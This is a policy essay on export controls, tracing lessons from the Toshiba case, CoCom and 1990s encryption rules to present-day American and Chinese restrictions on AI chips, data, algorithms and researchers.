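Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, a spread that reflects the dispute over the case more than the harm. Several people had reasons to push the figure up or down. A CIA officer recalled in CIA's *The Toshiba Case* that many Defense Department officials used and leaked the agency's information to argue for more spending on submarines. Toshiba claimed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, that the Soviet Union already had similar French equipment. But even the lowest estimate is more than 30 times what the two sales brought in, and the United States, which had to pay for the damage, received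 none of that money.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million. That would have deterred a company that expected to get caught. The criminal penalty was weaker than it looked because prosecutors had only three years to bring charges. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, that limit had passed for the sale of the machines, so a Tokyo court convicted the company and two executives only over the parts and software they supplied afterwards. Criminal penalties don't deter a smuggler who expects the time limit to pass before investigators find the crime.

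A U.S. Defense Science Board task force had warned about this kind of equipment years earlier, in *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). The report is usually called the Bucy report, after the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The task force studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and ranked 17 ways technology passes from one country to another. Complete factories came at the top, followed by licenses with extensive teaching and by joint ventures. Sales of finished products were near the bottom, with sales brochures and trade exhibitions. The task force had found that engineers can rarely learn how to make a product by taking it apart.

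It therefore advised controlling design and manufacturing know-how and freeing most products, except those of direct military significance. It also recommended strict control of "keystone" equipment, the one specialised machine that completes an otherwise general-purpose production line. The Toshiba machines fit that description. The report gave no weight to a buyer's promise to use manufacturing equipment peacefully, since the seller cannot enforce it. It described lead time as extremely perishable, because a follower benefits from its own work and from the general spread of knowledge, while the leader can rely only on its own work.

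Many members of the task force and its subcommittees came from companies that stood to gain from freer product sales and from protecting their manufacturing secrets. Their advice was still sensible for the problem they had, which was to stop the Soviet Union from learning to make Western technology. The report also made an exception that matters a great deal for AI chips. It asked officials to judge products by their "intrinsic utility", because a product may also be dangerous for what its owner can do with it.

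### How much of the Soviet lag the embargo caused

By the 1980s Soviet technology was far behind the West's. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) reported an American lead ranging from at least three years in internal memory to more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. The gap in quantity was greater. CIA analysts suspected that Soviet factories made between a thousandth and a hundredth as many microprocessors as the 60 million that companies in the non-communist world shipped in 1983. Both National Academies panels put the average Soviet lag across key technologies at five to ten years, and the second found no sign that Soviet acquisitions had reduced the West's lead.

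The CIA attributed the Soviet lag to domestic causes and did not list CoCom's embargo among them. Its list starts with central planning, which could not adjust quickly when a design changed and left factories short of critical components. It also includes secrecy that kept engineers from learning about one another's work, production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, and officials who feared that computers would loosen the state's hold on information. Goodman's account of ordinary users also suggests domestic causes. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union, because the factories that made the computers had no reason to care about the customers. Western rules were not keeping the parts away, since these machines were Soviet-made.

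The Soviet Union's purchase of a complete Japanese factory in the 1970s comes close to an experiment. The factory made plated-wire memory, which stores data on magnetically coated wires. The contract included extensive documentation, so the Soviet side got exactly what the Bucy report described as most important to withhold. The Japanese handed over the plant in Yerevan in December 1976. It could produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5% of its capacity for that period. CIA analysts traced the shortfall to poor-quality Soviet metals. The Japanese firm had meanwhile given up plated-wire memory.

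Gustafson concluded in 1981 that the obstacles inside the Soviet Union mattered far more than the strictest embargo the West could devise. But he thought the case for controls was clear in fields where Soviet engineers were already strong, mostly military ones, because those engineers could learn a lot from a foreign machine.

Russian computer scientists who lived under the embargo gave it more weight. They and their American coauthors (Goodman and colleagues) wrote that security policies on both sides had forced the Soviet supercomputer industry to develop largely on its own. Its designers could not use Western components, so they compensated with unusual designs that ran many slow processors at once, and their users put great effort into better algorithms. The Russian authors considered these efforts very successful for the highest-priority work. But the Soviet government chose some of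 this isolation. Its travel restrictions kept specialists away from Western colleagues, and in the years when the gap was opening, the country acquired less Western technology than it could have.

So central planning probably explains most of the lag in making computers, while the embargo had more effect on how many good foreign machines Soviet institutions could use. Nobody has measured the second effect reliably. In 1985 the Defense Department tried to calculate what technology transfer was worth to the Soviet Union and what it cost the West, but the 1987 National Academies panel found both the method and the results unconvincing. Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", but we can be confident mainly that the Soviet Union stayed behind while CoCom existed.

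### Encryption, a control on algorithms

CoCom dealt mostly with machines. The clearest test of a control on algorithms came in the 1990s, when the United States tried to restrict the export of encryption, the mathematics that scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996 the government classed encryption software as a munition, along with missiles and tanks, because its intelligence agencies wanted to be able to read foreigners' messages.

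The rules set a threshold here too, letting companies readily export mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which gives about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser by trying keys for eight days on a network of borrowed computers. Versions for American customers used 128-bit keys, which were far too long for anyone to find this way.

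Foreigners who wanted strong encryption could get it anyway. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. In 1994 the State Department ruled that a textbook on cryptography could leave the country freely but that a disk with the book's code needed a license. Because the rules did not cover printed books, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

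Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 to challenge the rules after the government told him he needed a license to publish his own encryption method and its source code. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in 1999 two of three appeals judges found that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on that speech. The appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The case therefore left the constitutional question less settled than people often suppose, although another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

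By then foreign companies were supplying much of the encryption that American companies could not export. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign products that were no worse. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let them export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review. It also let people post open source code as long as they notified the government. Later that year the United States chose a Belgian design as its new encryption standard.

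The control failed to deny strong encryption to capable foreign governments or determined individuals, but it did affect everybody else. For years, people outside North America who used an ordinary browser got weak encryption by default, and few of them looked for anything better. Some of the weakness remained after the rules ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, and the victims included Americans.

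### What carries over to AI

Soviet engineers got IBM's programs with little trouble, then spent years failing to build machines as good as IBM's. AI methods are more like the software, and like encryption, because anyone who understands a method can use it anywhere. Chips and the machines that make them are more like the hardware. But an encryption program runs on any personal computer, while a method for training a leading AI model is of limited use without a great many chips. Denying a rival the hardware can therefore reduce the value of a leaked algorithm, which was not possible with encryption.

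The Bucy report's advice applies differently to chipmaking machines and AI chips. The machines are exactly what the report meant by keystone equipment. An AI chip is a finished product, and selling one teaches the buyer little about how to make another, so the report's general rule would favor allowing the sale. But the buyer can immediately use the chip to train and run models, and the report made an exception for products with this kind of intrinsic utility. Whether chips should be controlled depends on whether a government is trying to prevent a Chinese chip industry or Chinese AI.

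Export controls still depend on allies, as they did in the Cold War, but allied support is now harder to secure. Galeev and Sastry point out that CoCom was in place before transistors transformed electronics, whereas the United States is assembling a coalition in the middle of the race, from countries that also do a great deal of business with China. They also think that any control on chips will need a way to track them after the sale, which CoCom never had and BIS still lacked when they wrote.

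China differs from the Soviet Union in ways that mostly favor China. It sells worldwide, so its companies can earn back the cost of developing a substitute, while the Soviet Union exported few of its computers. It can retaliate by withholding materials such as rare earths. It has recruited engineers from leading foreign chip companies and graduates from universities around the world, which the Soviet Union could hardly attempt. Its AI companies compete for customers instead of filling state production quotas. If central planning caused most of the Soviet lag, the Soviet case gives little reason to expect controls to put China five or ten years behind.

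The other large difference is the speed of the technology, which strengthens controls in some ways and weakens them in others. A three-year slip like Ryad's set the Soviet Union back less than one generation of computers. In AI, with effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, a country three years behind would have less than a thousandth of the leader's. Smuggled chips also go out of date quickly, so a rival that depends on them must keep smuggling ever larger quantities. But officials have less time to revise a threshold before it is obsolete, and methods spread within months. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI spreads like other software and that leads therefore do not last, citing a gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. That is good evidence of how quickly a follower can reach a similar test score,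 but weak evidence of how many people it can serve, or how many experiments it can run, with the chips it has.

Gustafson's exception may be his most important finding for AI export controls. He thought controls achieved little where the Soviet Union was too disorganised to use what it obtained, and most where its engineers were good enough to build on it. Chinese AI researchers plainly belong in the second group. A shipment of advanced chips would help a strong Chinese laboratory far more than the Yerevan factory helped Soviet computing. Stopping the shipment would therefore achieve more, but the laboratory would also be better able to work around the loss.

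## Restricting data

Data are the easiest of the three inputs to copy, which casts doubt on the third premise of the case for controls, that a government can keep most of the supply from its rival. But some data are much more widely held than others. Millions of computers hold a copy of Wikipedia, while only the air force that operates a radar has recordings of how it performs in bad weather. The table sorts training data by who has them and how easily a rival could do without them.

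| Kind of data | Who holds them | Where they are | Could someone copy them unnoticed? | Would another set serve as well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone who collects it | Worldwide | Yes, and usually openly | Mostly |
| Licensed and proprietary collections | Publishers, archives, software companies | Their own servers, and often pirate sites | Often | Usually, for general training |
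| Personal records | Hospitals, banks, data brokers | Mostly where the people live | Often, and brokers sell them | Often for training, never for spying on particular people |
| Data from deployed products | The company that runs the product | Wherever the company or the law puts them | Sometimes, though large video archives are hard to move | Partly, since roads and habits differ |
| Military and sensor data | Armed forces and contractors | Closed networks | With difficulty | Rarely |
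| Expert-written and machine-generated examples | AI developers and their suppliers | Developers' servers | Yes, because the files are small | Yes, for a developer with money or a good model |

### Text, books and made-to-order examples

Text is essential for training language models, but they learn mostly from public text, which nobody can withhold. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, regularly copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. Most of GPT-3's training text came from there. The US government could order Common Crawl to block Chinese users, but they could still get years of its archives elsewhere or write programs to collect pages themselves. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than twice as many as the American company Meta used for Llama 3 a year earlier.

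Reusing text also limits the damage from a shortage. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 experiments that training on the same text for up to four passes works nearly as well as training on an equal amount of new text. Each further pass helps less.

Books and other copyrighted collections are hard to control even though they have owners. In 2025 an American judge found that Anthropic had downloaded over seven million pirated books from online libraries, and had later bought and scanned millions of printed ones. A Chinese company can do the same. Unreleased material, such as a company's private code, can't be obtained in either of these ways, but a developer who only wants examples of good programming can use the enormous amount of public code.

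AI developers also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult problems with model answers. China has plenty of these professionals, so a ban on selling it such examples would cost Chinese developers some money and perhaps delay them by a few months.

Machines can write examples too. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 learned to reason largely by attempting problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek then picked out about 600,000 of the worked solutions and used them for further training. Developers call such material synthetic data, and it substitutes very well for human work where a machine can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Elsewhere it is less reliable. A simulator can produce endless road scenes, but only with the hazards its programmers knew about. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of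 models trains on unfiltered text from the one before, the models gradually lose the rarer cases. (Training on the outputs of a competitor's model is a separate problem, and a bigger one for export controls.)

Generating and checking synthetic data takes a lot of compute, so a country that uses it to replace missing data needs more chips. If the country is also short of chips, this leaves fewer for other uses.

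### Data that exist in one place

A company training a driving system for Chinese roads needs video of those roads, and the Chinese government controls the best source. Tesla, the American carmaker, has stored the data from its Chinese cars in Shanghai since 2021. It spent the following years asking regulators for permission to export the data, according to TimesLIVE's *Musk pushes plan for China data to power Tesla's AI ambitions* (2024). In January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, complained that China would not let Tesla send training video abroad and that the US government would not let it train in China. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla worked around this by training on videos of Chinese streets that its engineers found on the internet.

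Fortune (2025) also reported that within a month Tesla was preparing to launch its driving features in China and warning customers that effectiveness might vary between vehicles. The restriction took away the main benefit of a fleet of cars with cameras, and may have made the product worse, but did not block it. It is unclear how much of the wait since 2021 was due to the data rules, because Tesla also had to find a Chinese mapping partner and satisfy regulators about privacy.

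Tesla found a substitute because people film streets and post the results, but nobody posts the radar returns of a fighter aircraft. Taddeo, Kot and Burling Nebe (2025) point out that government defense agencies have historically collected and managed most battlefield data themselves, although the spread of digital technology in defense is changing this. Military data also go out of date. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* warns that a military AI system will perform poorly unless its developers frequently update the training data and keep them close to real operating conditions. A spy who copies an archive of military recordings has to come back when the other side changes its equipment, so a single leak may only interrupt the shortage, whereas it would end a shortage of public text.

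If military data are so particular, civilian data should be of little use to an army. CSET's *Messier than Oil* (2020) argues that developers can rarely transfer commercial data, or models trained on them, to military operations, because each application depends on its environment. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the CSET work by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example that recordings of city traffic would not help a self-driving tank cross ground full of shell craters.

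CSET also argues that the advantage goes to the country that first has data for a particular application stored, cleaned, labeled and ready for training, which is not necessarily the country with the most raw data. This preparation is slow. A writer for War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, estimates from conversations with intelligence and other analysts that they spend up to 80% of their time finding, getting access to and cleaning data. Prepared data is therefore worth much more to a rival than raw data, and a government with limited means should guard it first.

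Targeting individuals is an exception to CSET's argument, because it relies on civilian records. Israel has reportedly used two systems, Lavender and Where's Daddy, to pick out and track suspected militants in Gaza (Defense One, 2024). The same article reports an argument that Ukraine cannot build anything similar, partly because it lacks detailed surveillance data on Russia's population. Data on another population would not be a substitute.

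### Whether China has a data advantage

If China already has more data than the United States, American restrictions would deprive it of little. The belief that China has more has been popular for years. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and author of the book *AI Superpowers*, called China the Saudi Arabia of data. Ryseff (2020) wrote in *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* that Chinese experts believed their country's larger population and lax privacy controls gave it a durable advantage. In 2026 American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* still listed "data availability" among China's strengths, but offered no evidence.

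The claim made more sense when the most impressive AI products recognized faces or recommended things to buy, since a company with more customers had more data to learn from. It fits language models badly because developers all train them on much the same public text. Judging by Common Crawl's archives, nearly half of that text is in English and about 5% is in Chinese. American AI companies also have users in most of the world and can learn from their questions. Chinese companies give many of their models away, and they receive no data when someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

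Chinese privacy controls are no longer so lax, at least for companies. DLA Piper's *China's data regulator means business* (2026) describes two national campaigns, in March 2025 and April 2026, against offenses such as collecting unnecessary personal data and misusing facial recognition. The state is less constrained and can requisition commercial data for military use. But CSET's point about preparation applies to requisitioned data too. Goldman and Grossman (2026), a strategist at the US National Security Agency and a data scientist at the University of Chicago, likewise attribute military advantage to the whole chain of collecting and processing data, then building and deploying models.

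China probably has more of some kinds of data, such as street-camera footage and factory records, because it has more cameras and factories. This data should help it with surveillance and industrial robots, but it is a poor reason to expect better chatbots or missiles. American export rules cannot affect how much of this data China has.

### What the American rules restrict

The main American restriction is the Data Security Program, which took effect on 8 April 2025. The Justice Department's *Data Security* page describes the program's rules as "effectively export controls". They limit the access of six countries (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) to sensitive data about Americans. The same limits apply to companies based in those countries or at least half owned from there, and to people who live there. Unlike the deemed-export rule for technology, the program's rules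 treat a Chinese citizen living in the United States like any other resident.

The rules apply once the volume of data passes a threshold within 12 months. eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) sets the thresholds by type of data.

| Data about Americans | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological profiles, such as of a person's proteins | More than 1,000 people |
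| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health records | More than 10,000 people |
| Financial records | More than 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | More than 100,000 people |

The threshold is zero for locations in listed areas around sensitive government sites and for personal data that a seller markets as being about government staff. The rules apply even if names are removed or the files are encrypted. Above the thresholds, an American company may not sell or license the data to the six countries, and a buyer anywhere else must agree by contract not to pass them on. A company may sign contracts with suppliers, employees and investors from the six countries if it takes prescribed security measures, unless the contract gives access to genomes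 and similar biological data.

These thresholds are tiny by the standards of AI training. Location data from 1,001 phones would teach a model little, but it could show who works at a missile base and where they sleep. The Justice Department lists AI development among its concerns, but when it explained the final rule, it gave an example about spying. In that example, a hostile government uses AI to combine several datasets and find people whose links to the federal government are not apparent in any one of them.

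Commercially sold personal data has intelligence value. In 2023, researchers at Duke University posed as foreign buyers and bought records on nearly 30,000 American service members and 5,000 of their friends and relatives, according to *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026). They paid between 12 and 32 cents a record, which would put the cost of the whole collection at about $11,000 at most. In April 2026, the American military command for the Middle East confirmed several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel in the Persian Gulf.

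Some of the regulation's examples concern AI. An American self-driving company may not sell its cars' location records to a Chinese parent company that wants them for machine learning. A company that trains a chatbot on bulk health records may not license it to Chinese customers if it knows, or should know, that the chatbot can reproduce those records.

The exclusions matter more for AI developers. The rules do not cover anything lawfully available to the public, published works such as books and films, or any data that do not relate to an individual, including trade secrets. This program therefore does not stop a Chinese developer from getting web text, books, code and expert-written mathematics problems. The rules also exempt federally funded research, payment processing by banks, and the payroll and staff records that companies share with their Chinese subsidiaries.

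Even sensitive data can leave the country legally. An American scientist who shares bulk genetic data with a Chinese coauthor without payment is not making a forbidden sale. An American genetic-testing company may store its database with a foreign cloud company that is not itself covered, and that company may employ people in China to manage it, so long as nobody arranged this to evade the rules. The regulation also does not hold a cable operator responsible for an illegal transfer merely because the data traveled over its cable, since the operator, unlike a customs officer who can open a crate, cannot be expected to know what the data contain.

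The second American measure, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024, applies to data brokers, companies that sell data they did not collect from people directly. It forbids them to give identifiable sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to organizations those countries control. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the act and can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

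Neither measure has been enforced much. Licata, who used to help run the Data Security Program and wants it to succeed, wrote in August 2026 that it had "largely remained inert" since April 2025 and had yet to produce a civil enforcement action. The Justice Department put the program's running costs at about $15 million a year, and the administration's 2027 budget request included nothing for it. The FTC had brought no public case under the 2024 law by the following summer, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Looks to Leverage PADFAA Enforcement*. In February 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 13 brokers, some of which had offered information on who is in the armed forces. A month later the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, identified 33 brokers that had told California they sold data to or shared it with entities tied to the same four countries in 2025.

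Private lawyers have moved faster than the government. Best Law Firms reports two class actions from September 2025 that accuse advertising companies of breaking the Justice Department's rule. In July 2026, Law360's *Google Data Sharing With Temu Violates DOJ Rule, Suit Says* described a class action against Google over data it allegedly shared with Temu, a Chinese online shop. If such suits succeed, companies may start to obey the rule even though the government barely enforces it.

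### What the Chinese rules restrict

China controls a wider range of data. A company that doesn't operate critical infrastructure can send abroad the non-sensitive personal data of fewer than 100,000 people without any official procedure, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). For 100,000 to a million people, or for sensitive data on fewer than 10,000, it can sign a standard contract or obtain a certificate, which Asia Growth Partners' *Cross-Border PI Transfer Certification* describes. Larger transfers need a government security assessment. According to Bird & Bird's *An In-Depth Analysis of China's Network Data Security Regime Part III*, so does any export of "important data", meaning data that could harm national security, the economy or public health if it leaked.

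China's system may be more of an obstacle to AI developers than the American one, because its category of important data can include industrial and mapping data unrelated to any individual. Beijing has loosened the rules in places. Mondaq's *China's 2026 Automotive Data Cross-Border Transfer Guidelines* lists nine exemptions for the car industry, including one for data that are already legally public and another for non-personal information that suppliers need for research and manufacturing. DLA Piper's *New guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026) notes that the ordinary limits on personal data still apply to carmakers.

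China has also punished offenders, including its own companies. In June 2026 the Shanghai regulator fined Ctrip, a Chinese travel agency, 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for illegally sending personal data abroad without the required assessment. The maximum fine for serious violations is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Earlier cases involved a luxury brand, a hotel business and a property manager. As DLA Piper describes them, all these cases concern customer records, and none involves AI training. Regulators in other provinces publish less, so the full number of cases is unknown.

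### How much delay a data restriction could cause

The simple lag model gives a rough estimate of how long losing data would delay a general language model. If the loss forces a developer to use k times as much compute to reach the same level, and effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the added delay is ln k / ln 15 years. A 10% penalty (k = 1.1) would add about two weeks, and a doubling (k = 2) about three months. The present American rules do not restrict public text, books or code, so the delay they cause to Chinese language models is probably closer to zero than to two weeks. Neither the Justice Department nor Licata offers an estimate, and the rules have been enforced so little that there has not been much effect to measure.

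Restricting data delays a specialized system by roughly the time it takes to collect and prepare a replacement dataset. If a Chinese developer loses access to American chest X-rays, but 20 Chinese hospitals can each supply 500 labeled images a day, the developer will have a million in 100 days. Genetic data are harder to replace because populations differ. A developer may also need American patients' data to test a medical product for sale in America, but losing access to those data would delay sales there more than progress in China.

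Restricting military data could cause a long delay, perhaps a permanent gap in one capability, because a country can't get recordings of its opponent's radar tests just by waiting. But armed forces already keep these recordings secret, so better security would protect them more than a new export rule would.

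## Restricting algorithms and know-how

A training method is even harder to withhold than a dataset, because a rival who understands the idea can write its own program without the original file. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, drew heavily on other people's ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists 17 techniques used in V3's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. DeepSeek had developed only five of them. Even that share may be too high, since developers are more likely to cite their own work.

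Barnett's full list, which also covers Meta's Llama 3, has 36 techniques, all from public papers. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017. A Microsoft team published ZeRO, which divides a model's training among many chips, and a Stanford-led group published FlashAttention, which speeds up part of the Transformer by moving less data in and out of memory. Both groups also released their code, so engineers in Hangzhou could use it as soon as engineers in California could.

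Methods now flow in both directions between the United States and China. At one leading AI conference in 2026, mainland China and Hong Kong together accounted for more than half of the papers and the United States for about 32%, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that 40% of the articles the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025 had corresponding authors based in China, twice the share in 2020. These counts measure volume rather than importance, but American researchers would also lose a good deal if the two countries stopped reading each other's work.

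Companies publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives this example and notes that such secrets now spread mainly through employees changing companies, leaks and independent discovery. Independent discovery can be quick. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, and published its training method. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek also used distillation, but the published method worked for other laboratories too.

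### What the law can reach

American export rules hardly cover published algorithms and know-how, because they exclude technology and software that the public can already obtain and freely pass on. A researcher who posts a new training method online needs no license, even if people at a Chinese military university read it. A ban on publication would also face the free-speech objections that courts raised to encryption controls.

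Keeping a method secret does not bring it under export control either. The Commerce Control List covers know-how for designing and making advanced chips, but it has no entry for the general methods of training language models. BIS has listed AI software only rarely and narrowly. In January 2020, for example, it controlled programs that train a neural network to find objects in satellite images, but only those with a graphical interface for doing so. An exporter may still need a license if the recipient is on the Entity List or plans a forbidden use.

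The deemed-export rule, which treats showing technology to a foreigner as an export, applies only to technology that is already controlled. When BIS tightened the chip rules in October 2023, it exempted deemed exports from the new license requirements, so those requirements did not keep foreign engineers away from advanced AI chips. Older controls still cover some chip technology.

Companies therefore rely mostly on trade-secret law. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. The penalties are heavier if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. But the act does not cover an engineer's general skill and experience. California, where most of the leading American AI labs are, also refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees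 from joining a competitor.

The best-known AI prosecution under this law concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, then began setting up his own company and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The documents described Google's own AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They would have helped a Chinese company more with building and running a large computer than with designing a better model.

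A jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven counts of economic espionage. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. The seven counts of trade-secret theft stood, each carrying up to ten years in prison. But Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing.

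In October the State Department added sanctions against Ding's company, Zhisuan, and against the Chinese startup investor MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

The case shows both the use and the limits of prosecution. Google detected the copying and reported it, and The Wire China notes that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anyone. The authorities may therefore have stopped the theft before it helped a rival. But Ding had the first files for about a year and a half before he left Google. If he had sent them to China in the first week, no later punishment could have made them secret again. A year in prison is also a modest deterrent for an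 engineer who hopes to found a valuable company.

Foreign companies are harder still to punish. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company it had pursued for 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The case concerned a secret process for making white pigment. An AI method would have lost its value long before such a case ended.

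### Where Chinese AI researchers train and work

Border checks cannot detect what an engineer knows, so a country may best protect its know-how by keeping the people who have it. The United States has done this fairly well. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 researchers who had been undergraduates in China and were working at American institutions in 2019, when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted their papers. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities.

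Those ten included Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, more recently became chief AI scientist at Tencent. A few people this skilled can help a laboratory more than a stolen archive would, because they know which documents matter.

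A fall in the number of researchers arriving is a bigger worry for the United States than researchers leaving. Sheehan and Zhuang compare samples of authors from NeurIPS 2019 and NeurIPS 2022. The share who had studied for their first degree in China rose from 29% to nearly half. The share working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. More of China's best graduates seem to be staying at home, although the 2022 data do not show exactly how many.

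DeepSeek is a good example of what researchers in China can do. In a June 2026 analysis, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of Stanford University's Hoover Institution studied the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could trace, 145 had spent their entire careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had worked or studied in the United States, and most of them are now in China.

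Johnston and Zegart also found that 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, which seems to contradict Sheehan and Zhuang, but the two studies sampled different people. Sheehan and Zhuang took researchers already working in America, so they missed anyone who had gone home before 2019. Johnston and Zegart took people who had written papers for a Chinese company, most of whom would naturally live in China. Neither study measures the share of all Chinese AI researchers in America who return.

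The 145 who never left matter more for export controls, because no American rule on visas, hiring or deemed exports would have affected their training. Such rules can still affect the researchers who did come, and may drive them away. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. In a well-known earlier case, American officials accused Qian Xuesen, a founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, of communist sympathies in 1950. They kept him under watch for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile program.

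### Skill that documents do not carry

Laboratories also have knowledge that nobody has written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully explain, such as how to ride a bicycle. If building advanced AI takes a lot of it, a rival will gain less from published papers and stolen files than it might seem.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a bold version of this argument about nuclear weapons in 1995. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who said they relied heavily on judgment because their computer models left out part of the physics. Newcomers, the designers said, needed years to learn when to trust the models. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb, even if the documents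 survived.

The early bomb programs give this some support. The Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of that bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took another four years to test its own. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, decided in 1947 to build a bomb and needed more than five years to do it. However, both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, which probably delayed them more than a lack of skill did. In an American experiment in the 1960s, three young physicists with no weapons experience designed a credible bomb from public sources in about three person-years, though they did not have to build it.

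Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli extended the argument to other weapons in 2019. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to match Britain's new battleship, the Dreadnought. China struggled for much longer to match the American F-22 fighter, despite extensive cyber espionage. Gilli and Gilli explain the difference by the complexity of modern weapons, which have so many interacting parts that the knowledge of how to make them work is spread across whole organisations. A spy who copies the drawings does not get that knowledge. Jet engines were among their best examples, and China has since fitted its own engines to its J-20 fighter and built the aircraft in large numbers. The need for tacit knowledge seems to have delayed China by a decade or more without stopping it.

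AI depends less on such knowledge in one respect. A training program describes exactly what the computer will do, so a researcher who runs it on the same data will get much the same model. Tests are also cheaper and quicker than those for bombs or jet engines. A researcher can try an idea on a small model one week and correct it the next.

Large training runs require practical know-how. When Meta trained the biggest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run broke down unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware. Engineers must notice such faults quickly and restart without losing much work. They also choose many settings, such as how far the program adjusts the weights at each step, and a bad choice can waste the entire run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that it was nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer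 with one older training procedure in batches of more than 128 examples. But another group got the same procedure to work almost as well as the modern one by using the right settings.

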